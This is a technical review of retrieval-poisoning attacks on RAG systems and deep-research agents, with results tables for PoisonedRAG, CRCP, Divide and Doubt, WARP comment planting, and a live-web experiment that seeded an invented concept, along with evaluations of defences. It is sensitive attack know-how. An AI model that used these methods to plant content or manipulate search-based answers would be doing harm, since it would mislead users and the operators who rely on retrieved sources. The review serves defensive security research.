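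Li and colleagues tested seven retrievers on economics, psychology, biology and robotics queries from BRIGHT, a benchmark with difficult queries. Each subject had about 100 queries and 50,000 to 62,000 documents. They edited every relevant document and measured recall@50, the share of relevant documents that reach the top 50, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. The table shows averages across the four subjects.

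| Retriever | Recall@50 before | Recall@50 after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 15% |
| E5-Mistral | 39.6% | 35.4% | 11% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 5% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 1% |

The attack was most effective against a close relative of the substitute model, Qwen1.5-4B, hiding about one in seven of the documents that a search would otherwise have found. On five of the other retrievers, it hid about one in sixteen or fewer. An attacker who guesses the right model family may therefore do much better than one who guesses wrong. Adding more tokens made little difference.

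Li and colleagues use topic clusters to explain why the attack transfers between models. They argue that any good retriever gives similar vectors to texts on the same topic, so a document that leaves its cluster on the substitute model should also leave it on the target model. Their own check supports this only weakly. They selected cases in which the edit had not raised the document's similarity to the query on the substitute. Similarity on the target fell in 59% to 80% of these cases, depending on the subject, but it fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 8%. Most documents moved slightly within their neighbourhood and dropped a few places.

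Another experiment casts doubt on Li and colleagues' view that most of the attack's effect comes from the contest between document and queries. By default, the attack compares texts using the substitute's first layer, which gives each token a fixed vector regardless of context. When Li and colleagues used the final layer instead, the attack lowered average recall@50 on Qwen1.5-7B only from 44.2% to 43.4%, so nearly all of its effect on this retriever came from the choice of layer.

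They also tried to promote a document with the method, by treating a random economics document as the right result for every query. The attack raised the document's recall@50 from 0.2% to 0.6%. They expect the method to be of little use for raising a document's rank among other relevant documents. It is thus an attack for hiding documents, and its results do not show that a query-free attacker could promote one under the same conditions.

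### What the attacker must still know or guess

Both studies present attacks without queries as more realistic. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues this more sharply, saying that query-dependent attacks require an unrealistic level of access, such as watching conversations in real time and inserting a passage before the system answers, and that freezing the data or using timeouts would defeat them. Its attack, DirtyRAG, is "query-blind", meaning that the attacker writes the passage without seeing the user's query. It is also black-box, and a language model can write the passages to carry any message. The abstract claims that the passages withstand standard defences but gives no success rate to compare with the figures for the other two attacks.

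The criticism applies to an attacker who waits for a query before acting, but not to PoisonedRAG, whose attacker inserts the texts before anyone asks the question. Freezing the data later would leave those texts in place. The attacker has to foresee the question, but not necessarily its exact wording.

The attacks differ in what they require besides queries:

| Attack | Queries | Retriever | Documents the attacker must read | What the attacker must change |
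|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box | One question, foreseen | Nothing | None | Add texts |
| Continuous-space attack, one target | None | Weights | The target document | Add a text |
| Continuous-space attack, clusters | None | Weights | The corpus or a good sample | Add texts |
| Li and colleagues | None real, some invented | Nothing | The document to hide | Edit that document |

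No attack in the table requires less than all the others. The cluster attack requires knowledge of the corpus instead of the queries, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker cannot read the corpus. The cluster attack paper defends this requirement on the grounds that anyone can sample a corpus by entering searches and looking at the results, while real users' queries are harder to get. That is plausible for a public search engine but not for a company's private files. The attacker in *PIDP-Attack* (2026) does not need to know the user's query but has to inject text into it, which is more demanding because it requires access to the path between the user and the system.

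Attacks labeled "query-agnostic" also differ in difficulty. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) uses the term for inserted rules that rank highly for every type of query an operator might send. Its knowledge base holds 60 rules, and a system that retrieves five returns a twelfth of them each time, so an inserted rule has few competitors. The rules all concern one kind of task, so the possible queries are much alike.

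Even the attacker in *Someone Hid It!* does not work entirely without queries, since a language model can quickly generate questions that a document answers. This resembles a concept attack with a synthetic sample of queries, except that the sample comes from one document instead of a subject. *MIRAGE* also builds its attack on synthetic queries, but tests it on the datasets' own queries. Of the attacks with published figures here, only the continuous-space attack uses no queries at all while it builds its texts.

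Its headline figures, however, come from queries that lie very close to the target documents, because each query had selected its own target. For a promotion attack, this leaves out half of the problem. With "first" referring to the ranking before the insertion, the chance of success on a random query q satisfies

$$\Pr\big[a\in\mathrm{Top}_k(q)\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[d\text{ first for }q\big]\cdot\Pr\big[a\in\mathrm{Top}_k(q)\mid d\text{ first for }q\big]$$

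The main test estimates only the last factor, at 32% to 50% for the top ten. If the target document ranks first for one query in 10,000, a rate of 42% guarantees the attacker's text a top-ten place in only 0.0042% of all searches. The text may also appear for queries where the document ranks lower, but the main test does not measure this. An attacker who wants many readers therefore has to guess which documents people's searches return, which again means guessing what people ask.

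Attacks that aim to hide a document are appropriately tested on queries close to it, since no other queries would have found it. Li and colleagues tested each document on the benchmark queries for which it was relevant, not on the queries their language model had invented. Their modest figures are therefore better evidence about real searches than the higher figures for the continuous-space attack.

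## The same attacks in a full pipeline: chunking, reranking and filtering

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker's passage enters the index exactly as written and the retriever's ranking is final. Deployed systems usually cut long documents into chunks before indexing them, often pass the results to a reranker, and may remove texts that look suspicious. A threat model for such a system also has to cover what the attacker knows about these stages and whether the attacker built the passages before or after learning of the defence.

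### Ten reused passages in the Harry Potter books

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their passages in OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that answers from documents its user uploads. They kept its default settings, including MiniLM as the retriever, and chose GPT-4o-mini as the language model. The corpus was the seven Harry Potter books. They inserted ten passages at random positions in the first book. They had already built these passages from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter, and each opened with a disparaging description of him. The software then cut the books into chunks, often mixing an adversarial passage with genuine text in the same chunk.

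GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books present Harry Potter. At least one adversarial passage reached the top three chunks for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative, as judged by GPT-4 and checked manually. Without its optimised suffix, the payload reached the top three for 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The retriever, MiniLM, was among the hardest models to attack with universal passages, so this choice did not favour the attacker.

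With 20 questions, these percentages represent 13 retrievals and 7 negative answers. The standard 95% confidence intervals are about 43% to 82% for retrieval and 18% to 57% for negative answers. For at least six questions, the system retrieved an adversarial passage but still gave a neutral or positive answer, so the retrieval rate alone overstates the harm to the answers.

The ten passages also make up a much larger share of this corpus than of MS MARCO. If the software cut the books' roughly one million words into 5,000 to 10,000 chunks, ten passages would be 0.1% to 0.2% of the index, around a thousand times their share of MS MARCO. It is hard to predict whether this corpus makes the attack easier or harder. Almost every chunk concerns Harry Potter, which gives the passages many competitors, but a novel rarely answers a question about its hero directly. The test shows that the passages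 can work on new questions and after a chunking procedure they were not built for, but not how often they would be retrieved from a web-sized collection.

### What chunking and reranking remove

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that most attacks aim at the wrong unit. The attacker raises the similarity between the query and a whole document, but the system searches chunks. If a chunk boundary separates the words that match the query from the words that carry the message, neither chunk does the whole job. To measure the loss, they divide the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's:

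$$\mathrm{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c\in \mathrm{chunks}(d)} s(q,c)}{s(q,d)}$$

A value of 1 means that one chunk preserves the document's full similarity. With 128-character chunks (about 20 words), the median for PoisonedRAG's documents was 0.32.

A reranker compares the words of the query and the passage directly and tends to favour a coherent passage that answers the question. It may therefore give a low rank to an adversarial text that has the right vector but doesn't look like an answer.

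Nie and colleagues ran three published attacks on known questions, first against a retriever and a language model alone, then against a pipeline with chunking and reranking. Two were black-box attacks, RAG Paradox and the black-box form of PoisonedRAG. The third, Joint-GCG, optimises text against the retriever and the language model together. The researchers also tested their own attack, CRCP. The table gives the ASR on the generated answer with GPT-4o, before and after adding chunking and reranking.

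| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% → 13% | 88% → 17% | 85% → 15% |
| RAG Paradox | 90% → 15% | 85% → 15% | 89% → 16% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% → 32% | 94% → 35% | 90% → 36% |
| CRCP | 93% → 92% | 93% → 92% | 90% → 89% |

Without an attack, the two extra stages hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy, which fell from 46% to 45% on Natural Questions and from 60% to 58% on MS MARCO. If these results hold elsewhere, many systems already have a fairly strong defence in stages that their operators installed to improve search.

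CRCP responds by making each part of a document stand alone, so that any chunk both fits the question and supports the false answer. The attacker also tests the text across several chunk sizes and against a reranker. This requires substitute models from the same family as the target's, or at least access to the reranker's scores, which is much more than PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker has. The attack's ASR still fell from around 90% with 512-character chunks to 80–86% with 128-character chunks. With small chunks, it fell further, to 70–77%, when the system encoded the whole document before dividing it, because each chunk's vector then also reflects the surrounding text.

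PoisonedRAG collapses more than the proposed explanation would predict. Its payload is already a short, coherent passage that answers the question, which a reranker should rank highly. A 30-word payload with a copy of the question in front has perhaps 250 characters and would fit whole into a chunk of 512. Yet Nie and colleagues report a median similarity ratio of only about 0.71 at that size, so they may have used longer documents than the original attack did. Their comparison also adds both stages at once, so it doesn't show how much of the loss each one caused.

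The evidence on which part of CRCP matters most is also inconsistent. According to the paper's text, it is the reranker term, whose removal lowers the ASR from 92% to 56%. But in the paper's table, removing the term for coherence within a chunk lowers the ASR further, to 43%. An independent replication would be valuable because the result has major implications for earlier attack figures.

### Why one question may need several passages

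An adversarial passage that survives these stages still shares the language model's context with the other retrieved passages. If genuine passages support the correct answer, the model may give that answer instead of the attacker's. An attacker can repeat the false answer in several passages, but passages written for the same purpose tend to resemble one another, and some defences check for this similarity.

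In *Divide and Doubt*, the attacker writes and inserts a coordinated set of five passages for each question. Four support the false answer in different styles and with different reasoning. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, then reports a later or independent check that favours the false one. The attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question.

The experiments tested an undefended system and eight defences with three open language models, using 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages. The table gives results for the black-box attacks on HotpotQA, averaged over the three models. An attempt counts as successful only if the model's response contains the false answer and omits the correct one.

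| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | *Divide and Doubt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages; a language model assesses them | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | Filters by meaning and grouping, then checks for conflicts | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | Removes unnatural text and suspiciously close matches | 6% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | Compares passages with the model's own knowledge | 48% | 63% |
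| RobustRAG | Processes passages separately and combines the results | 68% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model reason about unreliable passages | 79% | 81% |
| RAGDefender | Groups passages and compares their similarity | 92% | 91% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Selects passages that agree with one another | 93% | 92% |

Coordination gave the attacker almost no advantage when there was no defence, but it helped adversarial passages get past defences that compare retrieved passages. Much of this benefit came from limiting how much wording the adversarial passages shared. In an experiment with one of the models, removing these limits lowered the share of retrieved adversarial passages that survived filtering from 91% to 43%, and the ASR against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG from 44% to 27%. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG offer guarantees only when the attacker controls a limited part of the results, so inserting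 five adversarial passages when five passages are retrieved is an especially hard test for them.

The passage that casts doubt also helped when the attacker could insert fewer texts. These averages cover both datasets, all three models, all nine configurations and both levels of access to the retriever.

| Passages inserted per question | All support the false answer | One casts doubt instead |
|---|---|---|
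| 2 | 45.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

Two passages with different roles did about as well as three or four that all made the same case. The proposed explanation is that doubt weakens competing genuine evidence. If so, the benefit should be smaller when five insertions leave little room for genuine passages, but the gain was about seven points with either two or five. Some defences remove adversarial passages or draw on the model's own knowledge, which could leave some conflict even with five insertions. The averages don't show whether this is why the gain didn't shrink.

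### Filters for unnatural text and long vectors

A fluency filter removes passages with high perplexity, which means their wording is hard to predict. A vector-length filter removes passages whose vectors are longer than normal. Optimised passages often have such vectors when the retriever uses the dot product.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested both filters on a concept attack with ten inserted passages. They set each threshold at the highest value among genuine passages, so the filters removed no genuine passages in that sample. However, an attacker's passage can be as unusual as the most unusual genuine one without being removed. Both filters removed the original adversarial passages.

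They then built new passages designed to evade the filters. On E5, these passages kept most of the attack's success after fluency filtering. The length filter was harder to evade, because without unusually long vectors the attacker loses much of the advantage that the dot product offers. On Contriever-MS, the adapted passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of held-out queries after filtering, although earlier methods reached it for almost none even without a filter. The length filter has no comparable use on cosine retrievers.

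Fluency filters have a more basic weakness, because some attacks don't need unnatural text. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured an average perplexity of 143 for unpoisoned documents, 119 for Natural Questions documents stuffed with the query, and 74 for paraphrases from a language model trained to make irrelevant documents retrievable. A filter strict enough to remove these attacks would also remove many genuine documents. Token optimisation against Contriever gave 989, which is easy to spot, but against a multilingual version of E5 it gave only 113. The optimiser had rarely succeeded on that retriever, so the 113 comes mostly from failed attacks.

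### RAGPart and RAGMask: weakening the added text

Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore look at what makes a document similar to the query. Both of their defences assume that the attacker has added something to an irrelevant document to make it retrievable.

RAGPart divides each document into fragments, usually five, and encodes them separately. It then averages the vectors in every possible group of a given size. With five fragments and groups of three, for example, this produces ten versions of the corpus. The system searches each version and returns the documents that appear most often. With the dot product, the score of an average vector is the average of the fragments' scores. Suppose four fragments of an irrelevant document score 0.1 on a query and the fifth, which contains the attacker's addition, scores 0.9. The six groups that include the fifth fragment score 0.37, and the other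 four score 0.10. A genuine document whose fragments all score 0.6 outranks it in all ten searches.

After an initial search, RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time in each highly ranked document and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding some tokens causes a large drop in similarity, RAGMask discards those tokens. It then ranks the shortened documents again. Hiding legitimate matching words can also cause a large drop, so the choice of threshold affects how many of them are discarded.

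Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on four retrievers, with attacks that targeted individual queries. The table shows averages across the four retrievers, and its RAGPart results use groups of three fragments.

| Measure | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries returning a stuffed document, Natural Questions | 71% | 1% | 6% |
| Queries returning a stuffed document, FiQA | 63% | 1% | 3% |
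| Queries returning a trained paraphrase, Natural Questions | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| Queries returning a trained paraphrase, FiQA | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| Normal queries returning a relevant document, Natural Questions | 74% | 49% | 61% |
| Normal queries returning a relevant document, FiQA | 59% | 39% | 44% |

RAGPart reduced successful normal searches by a third on each dataset, although the paper describes the defences as preserving normal search. RAGMask reduced them by less, but its figures for attacks and for normal searches come from different mask sizes. In one FiQA test that used ten-token masks for both, RAGMask cut the paraphrase attack's success rate from 95% to 7%, while normal search success fell from 74% to 66%. With a more lenient threshold, the attack succeeded 28% of the time and normal searches 73%.

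The two defences also add computation at different times. RAGPart encodes each fragment only once, although with five fragments in groups of three it stores ten vectors per document. RAGMask encodes masked documents during every search. For 20 documents of 200 tokens each, ten-token masks would require 400 additional encodings per query.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence addresses a false document that is naturally about the question. This leaves a serious gap against PoisonedRAG, whose payloads changed most answers even without the copied question.

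Pathmanathan and colleagues expect that adapting an attack to RAGPart would be difficult, because one fragment would need an unusually long vector to dominate the average. In the example above, a fragment scoring 5 instead of 0.9 would raise the average to 1.73 and win six of the ten searches. The universal attacks on Contriever suggest that attackers can produce such vectors for at least some retrievers, although a filter on vector length might then catch them.

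### ProGRank: testing whether a match is stable

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, leave the documents unchanged and look for matches that depend on a few fragile features. ProGRank makes small random changes to the retriever's computation or hides random tokens, and repeats this 20 times for each candidate. Each time, it calculates a gradient g, which describes how the similarity score would respond to changes in a small set of the retriever's weights. One of its two measures compares the average gradient with the typical size of the individual gradients over R runs:

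$$\mathrm{Rep}=\frac{\big\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r\big\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

The value is 1 if every run gives the same gradient. It falls to 0.71 if the match disappears in half of the runs, making the gradient zero in those runs and leaving it unchanged in the others. The second measure penalises candidates whose gradients are sometimes far from their average. ProGRank subtracts both penalties from the similarity score, mainly for candidates near the top.

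Yin and colleagues tested three attacks on known questions: PoisonedRAG with token optimisation, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG, another optimisation attack. The table shows results averaged over the three attacks, three retrievers and three language models. Each arrow shows the change when ProGRank is added, and the last column uses a different quality score for each dataset.

| Dataset | ASR on the generated answer | Correct answers under attack | Answer quality without an attack |
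|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88% → 1% | 1% → 39% | 0.440 → 0.304 |
| Natural Questions | 68% → 0% | 17% → 38% | 0.175 → 0.225 |
| MS MARCO | 80% → 3% | 8% → 45% | 0.235 → 0.202 |

ProGRank nearly eliminated the attacker's answers, but the system still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On HotpotQA, normal answer quality fell by almost a third. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per query on average. GRADA, an earlier reranking defence, averaged 0.9 seconds and let the attacker's answer through in 3% to 9% of cases. When Yin and colleagues tested attacks designed to evade ProGRank, the average attack success rate stayed at or below 5% on each dataset.

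These tests used only 50 genuine passages per query. A large search engine would need a first search to narrow the corpus, and the experiments don't cover that setup. ProGRank also relies on optimised passages being less stable than genuine ones, so there is no obvious reason why a fluent false answer that ranks well without optimisation would fail its test.

### Passages needed and queries reached

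The effect of the stages on a query can be written as a product:

$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\Pr[\text{retrieved}]\cdot\Pr[\text{kept}\mid\text{retrieved}]\cdot\Pr[\text{answer changes}\mid\text{kept}]$$

In the OpenWebUI test, the system retrieved adversarial passages for 13 of 20 questions. The answer turned negative for 7 of those 13, assuming that no answer turned negative without a retrieved adversarial passage. If a filter had removed the adversarial passages for half of the 13 questions, and answers to the other half had turned negative at the same rate, the attack would have changed about 18% of all answers instead of 35%.

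Chunking complicates the attacker's budget because one inserted document can become several entries in the index. A single insertion may give the attacker several chances if each chunk is self-contained, or none if the message is split across chunks. The number of useful chunks is therefore a better measure of an attack on this kind of system than the number of documents.

Inserting more passages can compensate for filtering if the passages survive independently. If each has a 43% chance of surviving, at least one of five would survive for 94% of questions (1 − 0.57⁵). If the filter keeps or removes all five together, the chance that any survive stays at 43%. This is why variety matters in *Divide and Doubt*, and why five near-copies may be little more effective than one. A single surviving passage may not change the answer when genuine passages contradict it.

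Reranking should mainly reduce the share of queries that a broad attack reaches, because a universal passage can lie close to many query vectors without answering any of the queries. An attacker might recover some of this loss by adding passages, but each would have to suit a narrower group of questions. This is a prediction, because the tests here of reranking, RAGPart, RAGMask and ProGRank all used attacks aimed at individual questions. Fluency filters could have a similar effect by removing the optimised text that broad attacks depend on.

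## Comments on pages that already rank: poisoning web research agents

Most of the attackers described so far had to get a new text retrieved, usually by bringing its vector close to those of the queries. On the open web, an attacker can instead add a comment to a page that search engines already return for a topic. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) call this Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP) in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. It targets deep-research agents, which use a language model to run many web searches on a user's question and write a report with citations.

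The attacker wants the agent's report to recommend, or at least name, a chosen product, service or idea and to cite the page carrying the attacker's text, while the rest of the report stays the same. The attacker can do what any member of the public can do, such as reply to a Reddit thread or edit a Wikipedia article. They cannot change the search engine or the agent, and they add no new pages. They know the topic but not the wording of anyone's question, and they know nothing about the agent's language model, prompts, embedding model or reranker. They can use the same search engine as the agent. In the terms used for the other attacks, WARP is a concept attack in which the attacker computes no vectors.

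The attacker first runs searches on the topic and notes which user-written pages keep coming up. They then write a short passage that is relevant to the whole topic and post it on one or more of these pages.

Zhang and colleagues consider planting comments on pages that already rank more realistic than poisoning a RAG corpus, which they call largely a theoretical threat because outsiders rarely have write access. They overstate the difference, since Zhong and colleagues had already named Wikipedia and Reddit as places where outsiders can write. WARP adds the use of a page's existing rank.

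### Why one page reaches many queries

A deep-research agent splits a question into sub-queries and searches for each. STORM, an open-source agent that writes long articles, simulates conversations from three perspectives with three turns each. Each search gives a page another chance to appear. If a page had a 10% chance of appearing in any one search, it would appear at least once in nine independent searches with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Sub-queries about the same question are similar, so the actual increase is smaller.

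Zhang and colleagues measured how often pages recur by running 176 queries through three open-source agents: STORM, Co-STORM (in which several model instances discuss the topic) and OmniThink (which builds a tree of subtopics). The queries formed eleven clusters, each made of one to three questions and a language model's rewordings of them. Subjects included cancelling an Xfinity internet contract, brunch in Detroit and dating apps for divorced men over 50. They chose subjects where user-written pages were likely to appear and manipulation could do harm, so the sample favours the attack.

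Sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. For each agent, at least ten of the eleven clusters had a user-written page that appeared for two or more queries. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single page appeared for up to 48% of the queries in a cluster. This matches STORM's most frequent page, which appeared for 16 queries, if it belonged to the 33-query Xfinity cluster. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 queries, which would be every query in its cluster. But someone who didn't post the video can only comment under it, and an agent may not read the comments.

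STORM retrieved about 28 pages per query, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink. It also had the most recurring pages, with 163 compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. STORM's recurring pages included 37 of Co-STORM's and 23 of OmniThink's. One comment on a shared page could therefore affect several agents, at least when they use the same search engine, as these three did.

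### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues built GeoStorm, a program that sits between the search engine and the agent, instead of posting anything on the live web. GeoStorm adds the attacker's text to what the agent reads from a target page, but only when that page appears among the search results. The three agents searched Google through a commercial service and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

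In the main test, the agents read only the search engine's snippet of each page, about 25 words, because Reddit blocks simple downloads. The attacker's text praised a fictional brand in about 13 words. The experimenters added it to the page that appeared most often, to as many as three such pages, or to every page from one community, such as a subreddit.

| Agent | Pages targeted | Sessions that retrieved a target | Brand named, if retrieved | Brand named, all sessions counted |
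|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Up to three | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | One community | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Up to three | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | One community | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Up to three | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
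| OmniThink | One community | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The paper's headline figures, 38% to 51% with one page and 42% to 62% with up to three, come from the fourth column and cover only sessions in which the agent retrieved a target page. The overall rate is the headline figure multiplied by the share of sessions in which the agent retrieved one. For Co-STORM with one page, this is 0.506 × 0.606 = 0.307, so the brand appeared in the report in about 31% of all sessions.

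Even that figure may be too high for the full set of topics. The percentages for Co-STORM fit 39 mentions in 127 sessions, but the test set had 176 queries. The rest are presumably missing because they had no suitable page to target. If they count as failures, the rate drops to 39 / 176, or 22%.

The snippet test also gives the attacker an important advantage, because GeoStorm puts the comment in the snippet every time. A search engine chooses which words of a page to show in its snippet, and it may never choose a new comment far down a long thread. Zhang and colleagues describe their placement as conservative because they add the text at the end, but that is a disadvantage only if the text is already in the snippet.

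Their second test avoids this assumption. The agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and up to three of them ended with an added passage of about 130 words. The added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved in a session. Co-STORM still named the brand in 52.5% of the sessions that retrieved a target, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Over all sessions, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, respectively. These are the better estimates for an agent that can read full pages, though they assume that the comment survives moderation and that the search engine indexes it.

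Neither test used fully held-out queries. The experimenters targeted the pages that recurred most across a cluster of queries, and they showed most of those queries to the language model that wrote the text. The model had only 13 words to write, which left little room to fit the text to particular wordings, so the choice of page probably helped the attack more.

The attack's success varied by topic. When Co-STORM retrieved the target page, it named the fictional brand in 89% of sessions about brunch, 30% of those about cryptocurrency and 14% of those comparing a Roomba with a Dyson. Each percentage is based on few sessions. For weight-loss supplements, there were almost no suitable pages to target because the agents hardly ever retrieved the same user-written page twice.

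Longer text also worked better. On the Xfinity queries, eight words got the brand into 15% of Co-STORM's reports after retrieval, and 21 words got it into all of them. At 13 words the rate was 72% in this experiment but 41% in the main one, with the same agent, cluster and number of pages, so a ten-point difference between agents or strategies is weak evidence of a real difference.

Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial agents without posting false content, so they counted citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research, which cited one video in 19 of 22 queries about Xfinity. The share was 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI Deep Research. An agent may read pages that it never cites, so these figures are lower limits on what the two products retrieve.

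### Defences and their cost to the reports

The simplest defence is to drop every result from sites where the public can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM by blocking eight sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, which prevents any comment on those sites from reaching the agent.

| Measure, per report | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages used | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
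| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The paper's introduction claims that no defence it evaluates mitigates the attack without degrading the output, but the measured loss was very small. Zhang and colleagues reply that the scores mostly reflect how well the language model writes, and would hardly reflect the loss of first-hand accounts of a restaurant or a product. That is plausible, but it means the harm from blocking is still unmeasured, and measuring it would require asking readers whether the reports had become less useful. OpenAI's product already appears to cite almost no user-written pages.

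Another option is to have a language model check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive. Checking every page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but checking only pages from user-written sites would increase it by 7% to 11%, which many operators could afford. The harder problem is that honest users recommend brands too, and a filter that mistakenly removes their comments would remove what makes such pages worth reading.

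Fluency filters fail here, as they did against other text written by a language model. Three detectors based on predictability rated the manipulated snippet as more fluent than a randomly paired genuine one 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A filter for unnatural text would therefore remove more genuine comments than planted ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether manipulated reports stand out. The embeddings of each manipulated report and the clean report for the same query had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89. Clean reports on different queries from the same cluster had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.80. Reports on the same query should be more alike anyway, so two clean runs of the same query would have been a fairer baseline. Still, a test of overall similarity seems unlikely to catch one added recommendation in a 500-word report.

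### An invented concept on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University posted new articles, rather than comments, on the live web. Their paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studies a publisher who can open ordinary accounts on public sites and use AI search tools like anyone else, but has no access to any tool's index, ranking or model. The publisher wants the tools to cite the publisher's articles and repeat what they say.

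The team first asked ten tools 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The share of citations going to a tool's 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin. Of each tool's ten most-cited sites, six to ten accepted posts from ordinary users. When the team tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms, it found only low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

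In April 2026 they published 27 articles, covering the same three topics on each of nine sites. The first topic was a concept they had invented, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The second was an existing debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The third was an invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names, phrases or figures so that the team could recognise its content in an answer. They then asked every tool five questions per topic each day for a week.

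| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article, from the first citation on | Answers repeating a planted detail, from the first citation on | Answers citing an article, whole week (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) | 39% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) | 5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) | 9% |

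The middle columns are conditional rates, like the headline figures for WARP. They leave out tools that never cited an article and the days before a tool first did. Over the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited an article, and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The last column estimates the share for each topic, assuming the answers were spread evenly over the three topics.

The invented concept accounts for nearly three quarters of the citations. Even for that concept, a citation often had no visible effect on the answer. From its first citation on, Grok linked to an article in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a planted detail in 17. Perplexity linked to one in 13 of 35 answers and never repeated a planted detail.

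The keyboard was also fictional, but the articles about it did much worse than those about the concept, and none of the four English-language tools (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google AI) cited them. The likely reason is competition. Planted articles have no rivals when a question names the invented concept, but they have thousands when it asks which keyboard to buy. However, Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* points out that the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

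The successful case also shares a weakness with AgentPoison's trigger phrase, because people don't ask about a term they have never seen. An attacker would have to spread the term first, perhaps through an advertisement that prompts people to look up an unknown company.

The keyboard test is the closest to WARP's attack, which tries to get an unknown product recommended among real ones. At most six of roughly 335 answers about the keyboard (under 2%) contained a planted detail, while WARP's overall rates with one page were 22% to 37%. The studies differ too much to compare directly, since Liu and colleagues used new articles and current commercial tools, while Zhang and colleagues used an older model and pages that already ranked well. But the gap is a reason not to treat the simulation's rates as a forecast for live products.

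In further tests, summarised by Search Engine Journal, the site mattered more than the number of posts. The Fudan team wrote competing articles about five little-known holiday destinations, one for a site that the tools often cite and one for a site that they rarely cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. On the rarely cited site, the best result needed 20 posts, and 40 posts on the team's own WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

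### Which of these findings concern embeddings

Google's search engine chose the pages in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, and the experiment does not show how much that choice depended on embeddings. The recurrence of the same pages is a finding about web search, and it would be just as useful to an attacker if the search engine matched words instead of comparing embeddings. Liu and colleagues tested closed commercial tools, so their results do not isolate a dense retriever either.

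The WordPress result suggests how web search can differ from the retrievers in the earlier experiments. A plain dense retriever gives a text the same score wherever it was published, so if the tools had worked that way and both sites had been fully indexed, the choice of site should have made little difference. Either the search engines behind the tools rank certain sites higher, or they had not yet indexed the WordPress posts.

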